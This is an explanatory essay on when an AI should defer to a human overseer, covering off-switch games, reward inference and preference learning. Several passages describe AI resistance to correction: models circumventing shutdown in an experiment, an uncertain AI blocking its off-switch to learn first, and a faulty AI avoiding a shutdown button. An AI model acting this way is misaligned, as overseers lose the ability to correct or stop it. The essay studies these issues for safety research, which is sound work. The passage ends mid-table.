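The noisy-choice model of Benavoli and colleagues assumes that an overseer always has at least an even chance of choosing the option she values more. This rules out the type 2 overseer, who is right only 20 per cent of the time, and so excludes reversed preferences in the small example. It would not help with the misunderstanding about return shipping, where the AI needs to know which errors are likely to recur. Asking the overseer to identify her own mistakes would give the AI more data, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that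 people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

### How far a small error can spread

No model of a person will be exactly right, so an AI's designers need to know whether a nearly correct one is good enough. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied an AI that watches a person's actions and picks the reward parameters that make those actions most probable. They compared the error in the inferred parameters with the error in the AI's model of the person.

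Their first, discouraging result is that when a person can choose from a continuous range of actions, the AI's model can be arbitrarily close to her real behaviour and still lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. In an example based on theirs, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the AI tries to infer whether she likes high or low numbers. She picks 0.9, so the AI infers that she likes high ones. But suppose people who like very low numbers are a billion times more likely than the AI's model predicts to pick a number from a minute interval around 0.9. If the interval is a trillionth wide, they still pick from it less than once in a thousand times, so the model describes their behaviour almost perfectly. Yet her choice is overwhelming evidence that she likes low numbers.

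Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely, because the habit has to coincide with the very actions the AI observes. Their second result excludes them by assuming that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Then

expected squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) × average model error.

The model error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, averaged over the situations the person encounters. Improving the model therefore lowers the upper bound on the error in the reward. Because the bound is on the squared error, halving the maximum distance from the true parameters requires cutting the divergence to a quarter. The bound is weak when c is small, which happens when the person's actions reveal little about what she wants.

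Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates this assumption. In their experiments, however, small errors in the AI's model of a person never led to large errors in the reward it inferred. They simulated people who underestimated chance or cared too much about immediate rewards, and recorded ten real people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made the AI's model less like a near-perfect player and more like these people, its estimate of where they were trying to land improved steadily. This was an easy test in one respect, because the AI had to infer only one number, the position of the pad.

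### Teaching people to fit the model

The gap between the AI's model and the overseer's behaviour can also shrink if the overseer changes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, with people who compared short routes in a delivery game. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains an AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. In the game, each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1, and reaching the goal adds 50.

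Suppose one route goes three squares directly towards the goal, and another goes three squares away from it and picks up a coin. The first earns −3 points and the second −2. An overseer who adds up the points will choose the second route, but one who judges how good the decisions were will choose the first. If she judges decisions and the AI thinks she adds up points, it will infer that she dislikes coins, because the coin is the only difference between the two totals.

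The researchers told every participant how many points each thing was worth, so that they could check the answers against a known reward. They then tried to move people towards one of the two rules:

- **Showing the numbers.** One group of 39 people saw the total points for each route, and another group of 43 saw how far each route fell short of the best decisions. Compared with 42 people who saw neither, both groups gave answers that fitted the intended rule better. A real system could not do this, because it would need to know the reward it is trying to learn.
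- **Training.** Three groups of ten people each compared 50 pairs of routes. Training in either rule made people's answers fit it better. The AI then learned better rewards from people trained to judge decisions, but comparatively poor ones from people trained to add up points.
- **Training in one game and testing in another.** People trained to add up points continued to do so in a new game. People trained to judge decisions did not fit their rule any better than untrained people. They also reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect that they were tired.
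- **Changing the question.** Rewording the question also helped, but the effect was significant only for some rules and settings.

In signalling-game terms, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught the sender the receiver's code. The poor rewards learned from point totals show that agreeing on a code is not enough if the code doesn't carry the information the AI needs. Because the participants were working with points they had just been taught, the experiment cannot show how well people would express their own preferences under either rule.

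### Whether language models update on a user's choices

A language model that gives advice has no explicit prior or likelihood, but researchers can compare its answers with those of a Bayesian model. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using a simulated user who books flights. In each of five rounds, the language model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. For each feature, the user may strongly or weakly prefer high or low values, or not care. This gives 624 possible users, excluding the one who cares about none of the features.

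After each round, the researchers tested the language model on 100 new sets of flights. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. A Bayesian model that started with all 624 users equally likely was right 58 per cent of the time after one round and 81 per cent after five. Over the same rounds, GPT-4.1 Mini improved from 40 to 42 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 45 to 51. The best of the eight language models, Llama 3 70B, improved from 45 to 58. People who took the assistant's role for 48 of the simulated users improved from 39 to 47. Neither instructions to reason step by step nor extending the game to 30 rounds helped the language models much.

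The researchers then trained copies of three smaller models in two ways. Some copies learned to give the answer the user wanted, and others learned to give the Bayesian model's best guess, even when it was wrong. The table shows the percentage of correct recommendations after the first and fifth rounds.

| | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37, 37 | 36, 38 | 37, 37 |
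| Trained on correct answers | 50, 61 | 48, 62 | 43, 53 |
| Trained on Bayesian guesses | 57, 76 | 57, 75 | 55, 68 |

Training on Bayesian guesses works better than training on correct answers because the guesses depend only on what the language model has seen. After one round, nobody could know which flight the user will want next, so the correct answer depends on information the model does not have. The benefit carried over to choosing hotels and, to a lesser degree, to shopping for real products. All these language models are old by now, and Qiu and colleagues leave open whether the training would help larger models or those trained to reason in words.

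In one test, 500 real people took the user's role. They first stated their preferences and then chose flights, and their choices often contradicted what they had said. Every system did worse with them than with simulated users, but the language models trained on the Bayesian model's guesses did better than the Bayesian model. The Bayesian model updated its beliefs exactly, but it assumed that all preferences were equally common and that choices always matched them. Real people mostly like cheap flights and sometimes choose inconsistently. The untrained language models did well with real people from the start but didn't improve, which suggests that they had a good prior and hardly updated it.

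Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, examined the internals of the trained versions of Gemma. The version trained on Bayesian guesses agreed with the Bayesian model's recommendation 84 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the version trained on correct answers. Making one of the user's five choices random had no significant effect on agreement, but making three random reduced agreement for both versions. When the version trained on Bayesian guesses disagreed with the Bayesian model, it tended to favour that model's second-ranked option.

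The researchers also trained linear readouts, called probes, to recover the Bayesian model's beliefs about the user from Gemma's internal activity. The probes recovered these beliefs more accurately from the version trained on Bayesian guesses. But in individual cases, more accurate beliefs did not go with recommendations closer to the Bayesian model's. When the researchers transferred beliefs from this version into the one trained on correct answers, the latter's agreement with the Bayesian model rose, but stayed below that of the version trained on Bayesian guesses. So part of the difference between the two versions comes from how they use the beliefs they have inferred.

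Both versions put more probability on their chosen flight than the Bayesian model did. Their uncertainty correlated with the Bayesian model's at 0.61 after training on Bayesian guesses and at 0.30 after training on correct answers. Even perfect agreement would be desirable only if the Bayesian model described users correctly, and the behavior of people in the flight experiment shows that it may not.

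### Point estimates and ensembles

Most systems that learn from preferences do not compute a posterior. In RLHF, a reward model scores each response or course of action, and training adjusts the model to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible under its scores. This produces one utility function, with no indication of how many others would have fitted nearly as well. Methods that learn a full posterior exist, but Hong and colleagues say researchers prefer single estimates because these work better on large problems.

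A reward model gives a probability for each comparison, but this probability does not measure uncertainty about the overseer's preferences. Suppose she compares two options ten times and chooses each five times. The most likely difference in value is zero, but the data are compatible with a difference of about σ in either direction. If she splits 1,000 comparisons evenly, the range shrinks to about a tenth of σ. A reward model fitted to either dataset would predict a 50 per cent chance for each option. Only a posterior would show that the larger dataset is much stronger evidence that she is nearly indifferent.

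Training several reward models on the same data can recover some of this uncertainty, because the models may disagree where data are scarce. But if they all assume that errors are independent, each will count the misunderstanding about return shipping five times, and their agreement will wrongly seem to confirm the result.

The same limitation applies to the simulations by Benavoli and colleagues, who compared a single estimate with three ways of approximating the posterior. They generated 1,000 random utility functions and 30 noisy choices from each. The single estimate never led the AI to defer, while the three approximations led to similar decisions. But the simulated overseers had the kind of utility function and the normally distributed errors that the AI assumed. The experiment therefore shows that a rough posterior can be good enough when the model is right, but not how it would perform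 otherwise.

### When the players do not share a prior

In Benavoli and colleagues' model, the overseer and the AI share a prior, so she doesn't misjudge how much she has to tell it. Suppose instead that a type 2 overseer believes the AI's prior for type 1 is 0.6, when it is really 0.9. She expects one report against the proposal to lower it to 0.27, which would make the AI keep the status quo, so she sends one report and stops to save time. But her report lowers the probability only to 0.69, and the AI carries out the proposal. A second report would have lowered it to 0.36 and prevented this.

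The designers of a Gaussian process model could publish its prior, but a language model's prior comes from its training and nobody has written it down. The untrained models in the flight experiment evidently had a prior that people like cheap flights, but a user who prefers expensive ones cannot know how many choices it will take to overcome it.

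## How the AI's belief decides whether it acts, does nothing or defers

Once the AI has a posterior, it chooses between carrying out the proposal, keeping the status quo and deferring to the overseer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analysed this choice before anyone modelled it as a signalling game. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The action's value to the human, U, may be negative, and switching the robot off has a value of 0. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

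### Why a robot would leave its off-switch alone

If the human never makes mistakes, she lets the robot act when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative. In the refund example, acting is then worth 0.2, switching off 0 and waiting 0.6. Waiting is better than acting by 0.4, because it avoids the expected harm to type 2, and better than switching off by 0.6, because it keeps the expected benefit for type 1. The robot's incentive to wait is the smaller of these two differences, 0.4.

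This incentive is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot 99 per cent sure of serving type 1 would still gain 0.01 by waiting.

The argument depends on a link between the human's decision and U. Suppose that lightning, instead of the human, might switch the robot off, with probability 0.2. Exposing itself to the lightning would be worth 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, less than the 0.2 from acting at once, so the robot should protect itself from lightning but not from the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the robot models the human as an ordinary part of the environment, she is equivalent to lightning and the robot has no reason to prefer waiting.

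A robot that is certain about U gains nothing from waiting for the human's decision, because it would learn nothing from it. Waiting lowers the expected payoff if she might make a mistake, and makes no difference if she never does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear, and a toddler could not judge whether the car was doing it, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off-switch.

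### An overseer who makes mistakes

Most overseers are more reliable than a toddler but still make mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) presents a Bayesian version of the game, in which chance decides both the value of the action and whether the human is rational or "anti-rational", meaning that they always pick the worse option. Nobody behaves like this, but with only two options every mistake is a choice of the worse one, so a suitable mixture of the two kinds of human can reproduce any error rate.

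The robot's decision then depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and how often the human decides correctly in each of these cases. Acting is better than waiting if the gains she would wrongly prevent are larger than the losses she would rightly prevent:

P(good) × P(she stops it | good) × average gain > P(bad) × P(she stops it | bad) × average loss.

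This condition follows from the payoffs in the paper's proof. The printed theorem and its corollary give a different condition because of errors in their subscripts.

In the refund example, suppose the overseer reports her preference correctly 80 per cent of the time and is equally reliable when the AI defers to her. If the AI's probability for type 1 is q, deferring is worth 0.8q − 0.2(1 − q) = q − 0.2, while acting is worth 2q − 1. The AI should therefore defer when q is between 0.2 and 0.8, which means its confidence in the more likely type is below her 80 per cent reliability.

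| Reports received | Probability of type 1 | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | defer |
| One for the proposal | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.66 | carry out |
| One against | 0.27 | −0.45 | 0.07 | defer |
| Two against | 0.09 | −0.83 | −0.11 | keep status quo |

The AI stops deferring after a single report in favour of the proposal. The overseer's answer to a further question would be only as reliable as her first report, so even an answer against the proposal could not outweigh that report and the AI's prior, which also favours the proposal.

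The kind of mistake the overseer makes also matters. An overseer who approves everything is wrong only about the bad proposals, but deferring to her stops none of them, so the result is the same as acting without her.

The five numbers are sufficient only if the overseer's mistakes are unrelated to the size of the stakes, although Wängberg and colleagues present them as sufficient for any beliefs and any kind of irrationality. Suppose a bad proposal is equally likely to cause the overseer a loss of 0.1 or 10, and she lets the small loss through half the time and the large one never. Multiplying her 25 per cent error rate for bad proposals by the average loss of 5.05 gives an expected loss of 1.26 from her mistakes, but the true figure is 0.025. An AI that relied on the five numbers would therefore defer too rarely to people who take more care over important decisions.

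### Four cases in the signalling game

In the signalling version, the AI's belief comes from the overseer's preference dataset. Carrying out the proposal x has an expected payoff of μ(x), the posterior mean of its utility. Doing nothing keeps the status quo o and has an expected payoff of μ(o). If the AI defers, the overseer chooses between x and o with the same choice noise as in her dataset, and the payoff is the true utility of the option she picks.

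The main proposition of Benavoli and colleagues divides the problem into four cases:

| | AI certain of her utilities | AI uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer without noise** | Deferring is as good as the better of the other two actions | Deferring is always best |
| **Overseer with noise** | Deferring is never best | Deferring is best if the AI is uncertain enough |

When the overseer has no noise and the AI is uncertain, the proof takes a few lines. Without noise she picks the better option, so deferring pays max(ν(x), ν(o)). The maximum is a convex function, and Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the averages:

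E[max(ν(x), ν(o))] ≥ max(E[ν(x)], E[ν(o)]) = max(μ(x), μ(o)).

The left side is the expected payoff of deferring, and the right side is that of the better alternative. The result also follows without Jensen's inequality, because the larger of two numbers is never less than either of them, so its average is at least the average of either. The left side is strictly greater if the AI gives some probability to each option being better than the other.

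This proof doesn't require normal distributions or depend on how the AI formed its belief, but it does assume that the overseer knows everything relevant to the choice. In the File Deletion Game from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the overseer knows which operating system version she has, and the AI knows which version some code is compatible with. It can then be best for the AI not to wait for her, even though she is fully rational.

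Setting the AI's posterior variance to zero gives the two cases in which the AI is certain of the overseer's utilities. In the model, an AI that is certain is also correct, because it shares the overseer's prior and that prior leaves no doubt about her utilities. But the AI's choice depends only on its certainty, so, as Benavoli and colleagues note, an AI that was certain and wrong would behave the same way.

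### How much uncertainty is enough

The papers' formula for the remaining case takes up several lines, but it becomes much shorter if we consider only the difference between the two options. Suppose the AI expects the proposal to be better by δ, and let τ² be its posterior variance for the difference ν(x) − ν(o). The overseer's errors add 2σ² to the variance of the difference she perceives, which makes it s² = τ² + 2σ². With z = δ/s, the AI expects her to accept the proposal with probability Φ(z) and to stop it with probability Φ(−z). The expected gain from deferring, compared with acting, is

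(τ²/s) φ(z) − δ Φ(−z),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The subtracted term is what the AI would lose if her decisions to stop it were as random as lightning. The other term is the value of her knowledge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a formula with the same two parts for a human with logistic errors.

Deferring is best when the gain is at least zero, which is the same as

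τ²/s² ≥ z Φ(−z) / φ(z).

The left side is the share of the variance that comes from the AI's ignorance rather than from the overseer's errors. The right side is the minimum share required for the AI to defer. This threshold is 0 when z = 0, 0.44 when z = 0.5, 0.66 when z = 1 and 0.84 when z = 2, and it approaches 1 as z grows. If the AI expects the proposal to be worse than the status quo, the same condition applies with δ as the size of the gap, but the AI's alternative to deferring is doing nothing.

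The table shows four examples, all with δ = 1.

| τ | σ | Chance she stops it | Share from AI's ignorance | Share needed | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 21% | 0.67 | 0.59 | +0.026 |
| 1 | 1 | 28% | 0.33 | 0.48 | −0.087 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 12% | 0.33 | 0.70 | −0.065 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2% | 1.00 | 0.84 | +0.004 |

With τ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the AI should defer, but only just. It should act instead if σ rises above about 0.62, or if the overseer sends a more informative dataset that reduces τ below about 0.89 without changing δ or σ. When τ is 0.5, the AI thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the proposal is worse than the status quo, but expects the overseer to stop it 12 per cent of the time. At least four in five of those stops would be mistakes. An overseer without noise would make no such mistakes, so the AI would still defer to her, for a gain of 0.004.

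The only uncertainty that affects the decision is the AI's uncertainty about this pair of options. With the squared-exponential kernel, a prior variance of 1 and a length-scale of 1, τ is about 0.48 for two options that are 0.5 apart and 1.41 for two that are 3 apart. An AI that has learned a lot about one kind of refund may therefore act on its own there and still defer about something it has no data on. If the prior has the same mean for every option, δ is zero before the AI receives any dataset, so it defers about everything.

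Designers can make an AI defer more by making it less certain than its data justify, but this can make it less useful. Suppose its real τ is 0.5 and σ is 0.5, but its designers make it behave as if τ were 1. It defers because it expects to gain 0.026, but on average it loses 0.065. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated this effect for a robot with many possible customers and a noisy observation of what each one wants. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and exaggerated uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

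### Which proposal the overseer sees

So far the proposal has been fixed, but an AI that selects its own proposals also selects δ and τ. Benavoli and colleagues compare three rules for doing this. The "natural" rule maximises the expected value of the better option, proposal or status quo. The "collaborative" rule maximises the value of the option the overseer would pick, allowing for her errors. The "corporate" rule maximises the probability that she will accept.

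These rules can lead to different choices even if she makes no errors. Suppose the AI expects each of two proposals to be 0.5 better than the status quo, with a τ of 0.2 for one and 2 for the other. She would accept the safer proposal 99 per cent of the time and the more uncertain one 60 per cent of the time. But because she can refuse, the safer proposal has an expected value to her of 0.50 and the more uncertain one 1.07. An AI following the natural or collaborative rule would therefore choose the more uncertain proposal, while one following the corporate rule would choose the safer one.

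If the AI knows the human's utilities and the human makes no errors, any improvement, however small, satisfies the corporate rule. An AI that follows this rule can make many small proposals where one good one would have been enough. Benavoli and colleagues chose the name because companies that charge for use earn more when people interact with their systems more often.

### When the overseer's reply has a cost

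Suppose each comparison in the overseer's dataset lowers her payoff by c, and replying lowers it by another c if the AI defers. The dataset is complete before the AI chooses, so the reduction from the comparisons is the same for all three actions. This reduction also gives the AI no information about her type, since a false report lowers her payoff as much as a true one of the same length. Only the reduction from the reply affects the AI's decision. With δ = 1, τ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the AI stops deferring if c exceeds 0.026. If the AI is certain, it stops deferring for any c above 0, even if the overseer never makes mistakes.

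Since utility has no natural unit, Benavoli and colleagues set the cost of a reply at a fraction γ of the absolute value of the status quo. If the AI's posterior for that value is a standard normal distribution, its expected absolute value is 0.80, so a γ of about 3 per cent is enough to reach the 0.026 in the example. Oddly, adding the same constant to the utility of every option changes the cost of a reply, even though it changes none of the overseer's choices. In the refund example, where the status quo is worth 0, the cost would be zero.

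Benavoli and colleagues conclude that an overseer who values her supervisory role should not penalise messages. But if the cost represents her time, she cannot waive it. If she values being asked for its own sake, that value belongs in the payoff for deferring, where it would offset some of the cost.

### An AI that keeps only its best guess

In their simulation of 1,000 overseers, Benavoli and colleagues set σ to 1 and drew the variance and length-scale of the utility functions at random. The four ways of computing the AI's posterior, from cheapest to most expensive, were:

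- **Point estimate.** The AI keeps only the most probable utility function, as a neural network trained with a standard penalty would.
- **Laplace approximation.** It fits a normal distribution around that most probable function.
- **Expectation propagation.** It looks for a normal distribution whose mean and variance match those of the true posterior.
- **Sampling.** It draws utility functions from the true, lopsided posterior.

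The AI with the point estimate never deferred, because a point estimate sets τ to zero, which rules out deferring to a noisy overseer. Of the other three methods, sampling came closest to the optimal decisions, but the differences were small.

Benavoli and colleagues report how often each method led to each action, but not how much the overseers lost. Under the formula, the loss seems to vary a lot. With τ = 1 and σ = 0.5, an AI that never defers loses 0.026 if the expected gap is 1. If the gap is 0.2, acting is worth 0.20 and deferring is worth 0.43, so an AI that acts loses more than half of what it could have achieved. Its designers could tell it to ask whenever the estimated gap is small, but a small estimate may reflect a lack of data rather than near-indifference, and the AI cannot tell which from a point estimate.

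### Whether acting without asking disables an off-switch

In their February 2025 paper, Benavoli and colleagues interpret an AI that does not defer as one that disables its off-switch. They justify this by assuming that the AI proposes something better than the status quo whenever it can, so an AI that doesn't defer will carry out its proposal. By December they had changed the wording to "avoiding human supervision" and treated shutdown as a separate problem.

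The later wording is more accurate. After two reports against the proposal in the refund example, deferring is worse than doing nothing, so the AI keeps the status quo. It has avoided supervision only in the sense that it didn't bother the overseer with a bad idea. Acting without asking also doesn't have to prevent the overseer from intervening. If an assistant asks the customer to return the product without first checking with the overseer, she can still cancel the request or turn the assistant off. Separating these cases would require two versions of acting, one that leaves the switch working and one that disables it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine them in a single action that bypasses human oversight, and mention a lower payoff for disabling the switch as a possible extension.

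With both versions available, an AI that wanted to act would have a reason to disable the switch only if it expected the overseer to use it wrongly. The deferral formula shows when it would expect this, since an overseer who can intervene during the action has much the same power as one who can stop it beforehand. The proposition therefore applies to off-switches, but only to an AI's incentives in a model where disabling the switch always succeeds and has no downside for the AI.

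It also poorly describes the cases of resistance that researchers have observed. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models working through a series of tasks were warned that starting the next one would lead to their being shut down. Some models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes circumvented the shutdown to finish their work. Most models became more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which usually takes precedence over user messages. The models had an explicit instruction, so they did not need to infer from a preference dataset whether anyone wanted them to shut down.

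### Whether learning ends deference

The table with δ = 1 points to a more basic problem. If an AI defers because it is uncertain, and its purpose is to learn what the overseer wants, then it loses its reason to defer as it learns. The LessWrong wiki entry *updated deference* uses this to object to any plan that relies on uncertainty to keep an AI under control. An AI that believes humans know more about its goal than it does can let them correct it, but it can usually do better by observing them, learning what they know and then pursuing the goal itself.

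An AI that expects to learn more later may also have a reason to avoid correction now. Suppose the overseer is right 80 per cent of the time, and being stopped would shut the AI down for good. If the probability of type 1 is 0.6, deferring has an expected payoff of 0.4. If the AI could instead block the switch, watch the overseer until it knew her type and then carry out the proposal only for type 1, its expected payoff would be 0.6. It would therefore block the switch while it was still uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their game, in which the robot learns only from the human's use of the switch. They say that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide.

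If the overseer makes no mistakes, deferring is also worth 0.6, so any loss or delay from blocking the switch makes deferring the better choice. The choice also depends on what happens when the AI is stopped. In the signalling game, the overseer rejects only one proposal, so an AI that accepts her decision loses one opportunity but can continue to learn and make other proposals.

One might try to rescue the plan by designing an AI that does not expect to learn much from humans. *updated deference* considers three versions of this idea and rejects them all:

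- If the AI believes that human behaviour reveals nothing about the true goal, it has no reason to think that humans would pursue that goal better than it would.
- Human behaviour might be ambiguous because it serves every remaining candidate goal fairly well. But then the AI could probably find something that serves all of them better.
- If nothing the AI could observe would settle the question, it will eventually stop looking, average over the remaining possibilities and behave as if it had a single fixed goal.

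The averaging in the last case can go badly for humans. In the entry's example, the AI thinks the true goal is to make either paperclips or staples. A universe filled half with each does better on average than anything humans would plausibly do, so the AI would not let them take over.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* proves that a robot which interprets actions literally cannot always become certain of a person's goal from one action, even if the person makes no errors. For example, suppose two goals are equally likely, only action A serves goal 1, and actions A and B serve goal 2 equally well. If the person takes action A, the probability of goal 1 rises only to two thirds, because a person with goal 2 would also take A half the time. A second independent choice of A would raise it to four fifths, so the robot can still learn, but more slowly.

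New proposals are probably a more lasting source of uncertainty. Each one has its own τ, which is large again for anything unlike what the overseer has already compared, so the AI stops deferring on one kind of decision at a time. The objection's supporters have in mind an AI capable enough to predict her view of things she has never considered, so this would not reassure them.

If an AI has correctly learned what the overseer wants, she gets more of it when the AI stops deferring, because her own errors no longer get in the way. *updated deference* accepts this, and adds that if someone could write a prior that was sure to lead to the right values after enough evidence, the AI could learn at any speed and nobody would need to correct it. It warns, however, that nobody knows how to write such a prior. With any prior we can write today, the AI may become confident in the wrong goal and then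 resist correction as firmly as if its designers had given it that goal from the start.

### When the AI's model excludes the truth

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, uses a series of small games to show what can happen in that situation. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name of the assistance game.) The human is equally likely to be either of two types. A risky action is worth 2 to one type and −50 to the other, while a safe action is worth 1 to both. The AI knows that both types are possible and treats what the human tells it as evidence. But in 10 per cent of cases, a sign error by its designers makes it believe that the risky action is worth 2 to one type and 54 to the other.

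The faulty AI is uncertain about the human's type, but it believes that the risky action is better than the safe one for both types, so it takes the risky action whatever she says. In the deferral formula, its posterior gives no probability to the risky action being worse. No message can change this, because Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the types the AI already considers possible. The human loses 50 in 5 per cent of games, which lowers her average payoff by 2.5. Since she can never gain more than 2, she does worse on average than if she had never used the AI.

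Giving her a shutdown button does not help, because the faulty AI sees her instruction to shut down as one of her rare mistakes. Carey then tries several repairs:

- **Hard-coded shutdown.** The AI must obey the button, whatever it believes. The human can now ask for the safe action and shut the AI down if it does something else. She gets 1 in 90 per cent of cases and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.9.
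- **A way around the button.** If the faulty AI can avoid the situation in which the button works, it does so, and the average loss returns.
- **A large reward for shutting down.** The faulty AI now shuts down, but so does the correct one, and the human gets nothing.
- **A reward that makes the AI indifferent.** Shutting down earns the AI as much as it would have expected from continuing. If avoiding the button has a slight cost, the AI leaves it alone. If avoiding it has a slight benefit, for instance because the AI can use the button's parts for something else, the AI avoids it.

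The theorems about deference assume that the AI's posterior is correct, so these games do not contradict them. Carey argues that this assumption fails exactly when people need an off-switch, since they would press it in response to an earlier failure. Designers can check for some errors in advance. In a proposal by Milli and colleagues, for example, the AI follows human orders for a fixed number of steps and then checks how well its model predicted them. But Carey points out that an AI protected against some kinds of error will still resist correction when it has others.

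The practical disagreement is about how much designers must get right for the off-switch to work. If they rely on the AI's uncertainty, they need a prior that covers every way the AI might misunderstand its overseer, and approximations that preserve this breadth. Carey would prefer an AI that obeys a shutdown command as long as one small, verified part of it works correctly, although the game with a way around the button shows that obeying the command is not enough.

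In their December paper, Benavoli and colleagues also stop relying on uncertainty for shutdown. They give the shutdown instruction lexical priority, so the AI first compares its options by whether they obey the instruction and considers the task only to break ties. No gain on the task can then outweigh disobedience, however confident the AI is about the overseer's other preferences. They argue that such an AI would also have no reason to prevent or cause the pressing of the button. But it would still have to learn this ordering from preference data, which they say is hard, or receive it from its designers.

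## Overseers whose preferences do not fit on one scale

So far, each option has had a single value to the overseer, and she has always named one option from each pair. But people often decline to choose, for at least three reasons. The options may be equally good, as when two couriers would collect the defective product at the same price on the same day. One option may be better by too little for her to notice, as when one of the AI's two draft apologies is slightly clearer. Or her values may conflict. An immediate refund pleases the customer and an inspection saves the shop money. She sees both differences clearly but has no fixed rate for exchanging goodwill for money.

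The AI should respond differently to each of these reasons. It can pick either courier, and it should pick the clearer apology if it can tell which one that is. It cannot decide about the refund by examining the options more closely.

### What the answer "both" can express

If the overseer has to name one option, her answer looks like an ordinary choice in all three cases. If she may also answer "both", each pair has three possible answers, so n pairs allow 3ⁿ datasets instead of 2ⁿ. For eight pairs, that is 6,561 instead of 256.

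However, the AI cannot tell from "both" why she declined to choose. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, use separate answers for "equivalent" and "incomparable", which gives 4ⁿ possible datasets for n pairs, or 65,536 for eight. They note that practical systems usually discard a comparison when the person cannot choose. This removes the data that would show where her values conflict.

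The overseer can't tell equal value from a difference too small to notice, so no extra answer would let her report which it is, but a series of comparisons can distinguish them. Suppose three drafts are worth 0, 0.6 and 1.2 to her, and she notices only differences greater than 1. She answers "both" for the first and second drafts and for the second and third, but chooses the third over the first. If "both" had meant equal value each time, the first and third would have been equal too.

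Conflict can also leave a recognisable pattern. Suppose she judges four ways of handling a complaint by money saved and goodwill:

| Option | Money | Goodwill |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 3 |

She chooses A over B and C over D, because the chosen option is better on both counts. She answers "both" when comparing A with D and B with C. No single scale with a fixed threshold σ could produce these answers. On such a scale, her two choices would require the total value of A and C to exceed that of B and D by more than 2σ, but her two answers of "both" would require the difference to be at most 2σ.

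### A threshold instead of random errors

Benavoli and colleagues model the unnoticeable difference by redefining σ as a fixed threshold instead of the size of random errors. The overseer chooses z over y if ν(z) > ν(y) + σ, chooses y if ν(y) > ν(z) + σ, and otherwise answers "both", so she never picks the worse option. They regard this as the same limitation as choice noise, because if she had to choose between options she couldn't tell apart, she would sometimes choose wrongly.

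Her answers now also reveal something about how strong her preferences are. Choosing one option means the difference is above σ, and answering "both" means it is at most σ.

If the AI defers and she answers "both", the model doesn't determine which option she gets. Benavoli and colleagues therefore make the payoff a set, {ν(x) − ε, ν(o) − ε}, where ε is a penalty for the imprecise answer and 0 < ε ≤ σ. Suppose σ is 1, ε is 0.1, the status quo is worth 0, and the AI thinks the proposal is worth 0.8 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1.

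| AI's action | If the proposal is worth 0.8 | If it is worth −2 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out | 0.8 | −2 | 0.52 |
| Keep status quo | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer, with "both" leading to the proposal | 0.7 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Defer, with "both" leading to the status quo | −0.1 | 0 | −0.09 |

Deferring is worth {0.63, −0.09}, and the AI's best alternative is worth 0.52. Under criterion A, the AI defers only if every value in the set is at least 0.52. Because −0.09 is lower, it acts without asking. Under criterion B, one value of at least 0.52 is enough, so the AI defers. The general formula in both papers subtracts all of ε, even though she may not answer "both". Using that formula would change the set to {0.62, −0.10} but would not change either decision.

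Criterion A's caution about payoffs leads to less human oversight, because under A the AI values deferring as if the overseer's undecided answers will be settled in the worse way. In this example, criterion B amounts to carrying out the proposal unless she objects. Her objections could only remove harmful proposals, so without the penalty ε the AI would always have a reason to defer under B. With the penalty, whether it asks her depends on the size of ε, which its designers choose.

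The threshold also changes what an AI does when it is certain of the overseer's utilities. If it knows she can notice the difference between them, deferring to her is as good as the best alternative, whereas deferring would be worse if she made random errors. If it knows the difference is too small for her to notice, it has no reason to ask her under either criterion.

### Choosing with two utilities

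To model conflict, Benavoli and colleagues give the overseer two utility functions. Her options are again numbers from 1 to 9, and three of them have these values:

| Option | First utility | Second utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 7.25 | 1.79 |
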